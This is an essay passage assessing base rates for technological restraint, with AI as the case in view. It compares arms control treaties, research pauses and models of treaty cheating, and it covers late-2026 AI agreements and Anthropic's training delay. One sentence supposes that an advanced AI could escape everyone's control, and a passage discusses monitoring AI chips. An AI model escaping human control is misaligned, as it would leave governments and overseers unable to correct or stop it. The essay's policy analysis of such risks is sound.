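Governments did better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten countries that have ever had them, although dozens could have acquired them, and one of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, largely credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, but also note that nuclear weapons are hard to build. A similar agreement on missile technology has struggled because drones spread so easily. Some countries that seem to have shown restraint may therefore have been unable to build nuclear weapons.

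No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies at war refrain from using a weapon mainly because they fear the enemy will use it too, and that a treaty's legal status makes little difference. Nazi Germany killed people with gas but never used it against powers that could retaliate. The Syrian leader Bashar al-Assad used gas against his own people, who could not retaliate.

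The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 go further and ban possession. Scharre and Lamberth rate both as generally successful, with some exceptions. AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological history for clues about AI, says in its essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that no country openly has a biological weapons programme today. The word "openly" matters because the Soviet programme was secret.

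Scientists have also paused research. Vermeer reports that university and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. In 2015 scientists called for a halt to editing human embryos for pregnancy, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the first babies born with edited genomes. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped it.

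The table below applies several definitions of restraint to the six technologies.

| Definition of restraint | Technologies that qualify | Estimate if AI scores 9 | Estimate if AI scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country built it | None | 0% | 0% |
| Most countries that could have it go without | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | 99% | 4% |
| No country is known to have used it in war since 1945 | Nuclear and biological weapons | 97% | 0.3% |
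| The major powers have joined a treaty banning possession | Biological and chemical weapons | 51% | 3% |
| No country has broken such a treaty | None | 0% | 0% |

If AI scores 3, the estimated base rate for restraint is low under every definition, because electricity and the internet get most of the weight. The estimate depends on the definition used if AI scores 9.

A forecaster could soften this by coding an outcome as a share instead of a yes or no. If 40 countries could have built nuclear weapons and ten did, the case counts as 0.75, and the estimate for an AI at 9 is 87%. That makes sense if partial restraint is enough, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains why it may not be for AI. For nuclear waste, two power stations are about twice as bad as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case the relevant definition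 is the first one in the table, where the record is worst.

The 0% in that row is too pessimistic, though, because all six technologies were built, and those that nobody built are easy to forget. AI Impacts mentions spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions and the cloning of soldiers, and mirror life might eventually join that list. Nobody knows how long a complete list would be, or how many of those ideas would have worked.

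### Horror and military value

The similarity method assumes that technologies with similar ceilings tend to have similar outcomes. That is reasonable only if the ceiling affects restraint or correlates with something that does.

Scharre and Lamberth offer the best case that the score changes the base rate for restraint. They argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and are more willing to give it up when it seems more horrible. They summarise 44 historical attempts to control weapons, from poisoned arrows to cluster bombs, and give outcomes for 41. Twelve of those 41 concern nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, not counting missiles. Scharre and Lamberth rate 11 of the 12 as at least generally successful, compared with about half of the other 29.

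This comparison makes the most destructive weapons look easier to control than they are. Seven of the 11 successes concern nuclear weapons, and none of those seven abolished nuclear arsenals. They include agreements to keep the weapons off the seabed and out of space, which were easier to reach because the weapons had little military value there. The summary also covers only weapons that somebody tried to control, and Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception. The biological and chemical bans have another likely cause. People had prohibited poison in war since ancient times, long before anyone was thinking about a billion deaths, and later bans built on that tradition.

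Horribleness in their sense also covers much more than the number of people a weapon could kill, including the kind of injury, the risk to civilians, and the danger of upsetting the political order. States have banned lasers that permanently blind people, although such a laser would score 0 or 1 and it isn't obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after hearing that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it. The Catholic Church tried and failed to ban the crossbow, which threatened the social order.

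Nuclear and chemical weapons are the clearest comparison. The worst harm nuclear weapons could do is much greater, but countries have shown less restraint with them. The countries that have nuclear weapons keep them, while nearly every country has given up chemical weapons. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the decisive military advantage of nuclear weapons.

### Why powerful weapons are harder to give up

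Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why military value makes agreements so difficult. In their model, one country might secretly build a weapon and another watches for cheating. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal without inspections can hold only if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other country detects a programme that hasn't succeeded yet. The expression in brackets is therefore the total chance that the cheating becomes known. S is the deal's combined value to the two countries, which sets the largest reward for keeping to it. G is how much better off the cheater is if the weapon works than if the cheating is caught, and k is the cost of the programme.

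The more a weapon shifts the balance of power, the more closely countries have to watch each other for the deal to hold. Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. The chance of detection then has to be at least 44% if G is 60, and at least 89% if G is 100.

Inspections could provide this scrutiny, but they can also reveal secrets that help an enemy. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. They reached no agreement on aircraft, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but the British feared inspections would show how weak their defences were. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

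However high G is, the model allows a deal if inspectors could see everything about the banned weapon and nothing else of military use. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to this kind of inspection in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They dropped the idea of inspections anywhere at any time and relied instead on a sensor at a factory gate that could detect whether a missile coming out was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

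AI would be hard to inspect in this way. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Hatz reports that several researchers would therefore monitor AI chips, much as inspectors monitor uranium. The chips come from a concentrated supply chain, but they are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Somebody could also copy a trained model, a danger with no exact equivalent in the nuclear case.

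A technology's destructive ceiling is different from what a government could gain by cheating. A mirror bacterium that killed everyone would be useless to an army, so its high ceiling gives governments a strong reason to forgo it. For AI, the effect depends on how governments think the harm would happen, so two governments that agree on the score could act in opposite ways. If a government expects an advanced AI to escape everyone's control, even the government's own, it has little to gain from building one secretly. If it expects to control the AI and use it to build weapons or dominate its rivals, the same score of 9 gives it a reason to hurry.

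Economic value makes restraint harder still. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that restraint on chemical and biological weapons was easier because they are unreliable and hard to control. Nuclear weapons have great military value, but companies have little commercial reason to develop them. AI is extremely valuable to both armies and companies, so companies would still have a reason to build it even if governments stopped competing.

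A forecaster can add economic value to the worked example as a second attribute. Suppose the three civilian technologies and AI have large economic value and the three weapons don't. If AI scores 9 and this difference counts as much as three points of ceiling score, the chance of restraint falls from 99% to 84%. If it counts as much as six points, the chance falls to 22%. One extra attribute can therefore undo most of the effect of a high ceiling, and the forecaster again has to judge how much weight to give it.

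### Restraint over less deadly technologies

AI Impacts investigated three technologies that people had large incentives to pursue but held back from. Only one of them has a plausible route to mass death, which suggests that the ceiling is not a good predictor of restraint.

Some countries, including Italy, have banned nuclear power stations, and others have imposed expensive regulation. AI Impacts estimates that safety rules raised the cost of building a plant in the United States by a factor of ten. Its second case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. At worst, one trial would kill a few volunteers. Such a trial might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but none took place until regulators had approved several vaccines.

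The third case is geoengineering, which here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. For decades climate scientists treated even research on it as taboo. Opponents still argue that nobody has shown it to be safe, and they block experiments that might show this. A high ceiling on harm could explain part of this caution, because geoengineering could disrupt rainfall worldwide and cause famines.

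AI Impacts explains these cases mainly by social norms, regulation and memorable accidents. People blame regulators who approve something that kills people, but don't blame them much for deaths that faster approval would have prevented. People can respond strongly to a small, visible harm regardless of how bad the worst case could be.

Adding this evidence to the worked example changes the results most for mid-range scores. If AI scores 5, the estimated chance of restraint is 25% when nuclear power counts as unrestrained and 88% when it counts as restrained. If AI scores 3, counting nuclear power as restrained raises the estimate from 4% to 12%. Neither classification is quite right, because France built dozens of reactors while Italy banned them.

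There are two reasons not to raise the estimate further. First, AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted, so its cases show that restraint happens but not how often. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen more cases that AI Impacts has not investigated, including airships and genetically modified crops, but a list of technologies that people eagerly adopted would be far longer. Second, AI Impacts questions how tempting the three technologies were. A vaccine maker could not have captured most of the value of ending a pandemic a month early. AI companies expect to capture much of the value they create, so holding back would cost them more.

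### Agreement about the danger

Vermeer's cases suggest that restraint depends on whether the people involved agree about the danger. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research were a fairly small community discussing a narrow question of safety, which made it easier to agree. Restraint broke down over editing human embryos, which raised ethical questions that people disagreed about much more and gave many more people a stake in the outcome.

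Restraint on encryption came and went while the technology's ceiling stayed about the same, so the ceiling can't explain the change. In the late 1970s the US National Security Agency alarmed researchers by trying to stop them from publishing on codes. It then began talking to universities in public, and the two sides agreed on limited security reviews, which worked for a time. In the 1980s and 1990s banks and online shops came to need strong encryption, companies felt shut out of decisions, and the consensus collapsed. By about 2000 the government had dismantled most of its export restrictions.

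Agreement may not be the whole explanation either. Encryption became far more valuable in the same years, and people find it easier to agree that something is dangerous when they lose little by giving it up. Agreement also wasn't enough in the nuclear case. Many of the works Hatz reviewed contrast today's disputes about AI with the shared alarm after Hiroshima, but the Baruch Plan failed despite that alarm. According to one account in the review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

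People can only act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 restricted shells filled with poison gas but left a loophole for gas released from canisters, which Germany exploited in the First World War. According to Scharre and Lamberth, nobody fully grasped the horror of gas until armies used it. Governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, about fifteen years before the first studies of nuclear winter, so they cannot have been responding to the prospect of a famine that might kill billions. Researchers paused recombinant DNA work over a danger that later looked small.

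A score used to forecast restraint should therefore describe the worst harm that decision-makers believed possible at the time. This is ex ante coding again, but limited to the beliefs of people who could act on them. The forecaster also needs a perceived ceiling for AI, which will differ between governments, companies and the public. If an AI has a true ceiling of 9.9 but most governments place it at 4, it will probably get about as much restraint as other technologies that governments place at 4.

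Vermeer judged in 2024 that a pause on AI was unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks. An open letter had called for a pause in 2023, but developers ignored it, including many who had written or signed it. He thought an incident that made catastrophic risks obvious to the public might change this. Political change at home might also matter, even if the weapons' destructive power stays the same. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can open the way to arms control between enemies.

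### Steps towards restraint in late 2026

The perceived danger of AI had clearly risen by the autumn of 2026. A leader who calls for human control of AI reveals a belief about that danger, but restraint means that a government or company gives up something it could have had.

At a White House summit in September, President Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two did agree to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The channel might prevent a misunderstanding, but neither country had to give up any AI system to create it.

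They met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such a rule would be restraint on use if both armies followed it, but neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

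The Shenzhen agreement does poorly on Scharre and Lamberth's tests. Successful agreements usually draw a clear line, such as "no gas", and each side can tell whether the other is keeping to it. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies every target for an hour or approves a hundred of them in a minute, and a rival has no obvious way to check which. For now, the agreement is better evidence of what the two leaders want to appear to fear than of any change in how their armies will act. It also does not cover training more powerful models.

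Anthropic's training delay is a small example of restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and its main aims are better model security and better alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

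The company gave up time it could have used, a greater sacrifice than either president made. But the delay covers one stage of work at one company, and its rivals don't have to do the same. During the pause on recombinant DNA, by contrast, every laboratory stopped, so none gained an advantage by continuing.

Amodei's essay also proposes principles for legislation, including outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, separates these principles from the voluntary steps and notes that OpenAI wants to pace development too. These proposals are evidence that the leading companies see a serious danger, but a company has not yet held back just by asking for a law.

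A proposed US ban on superintelligence goes much further. Until it becomes law, it shows only that its supporters see a very serious danger.

If the ban passed, the United States would be giving up a technology before anyone had built it, which is the kind of restraint with the worst record. AI Impacts argues that such a ban could slow progress worldwide, because innovation tends to cluster in a few places and does not simply move abroad when regulation suppresses it. But Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless China also agreed to stop, a US ban might delay superintelligence by much less than the decades by which regulation set back the nuclear reactor industry.
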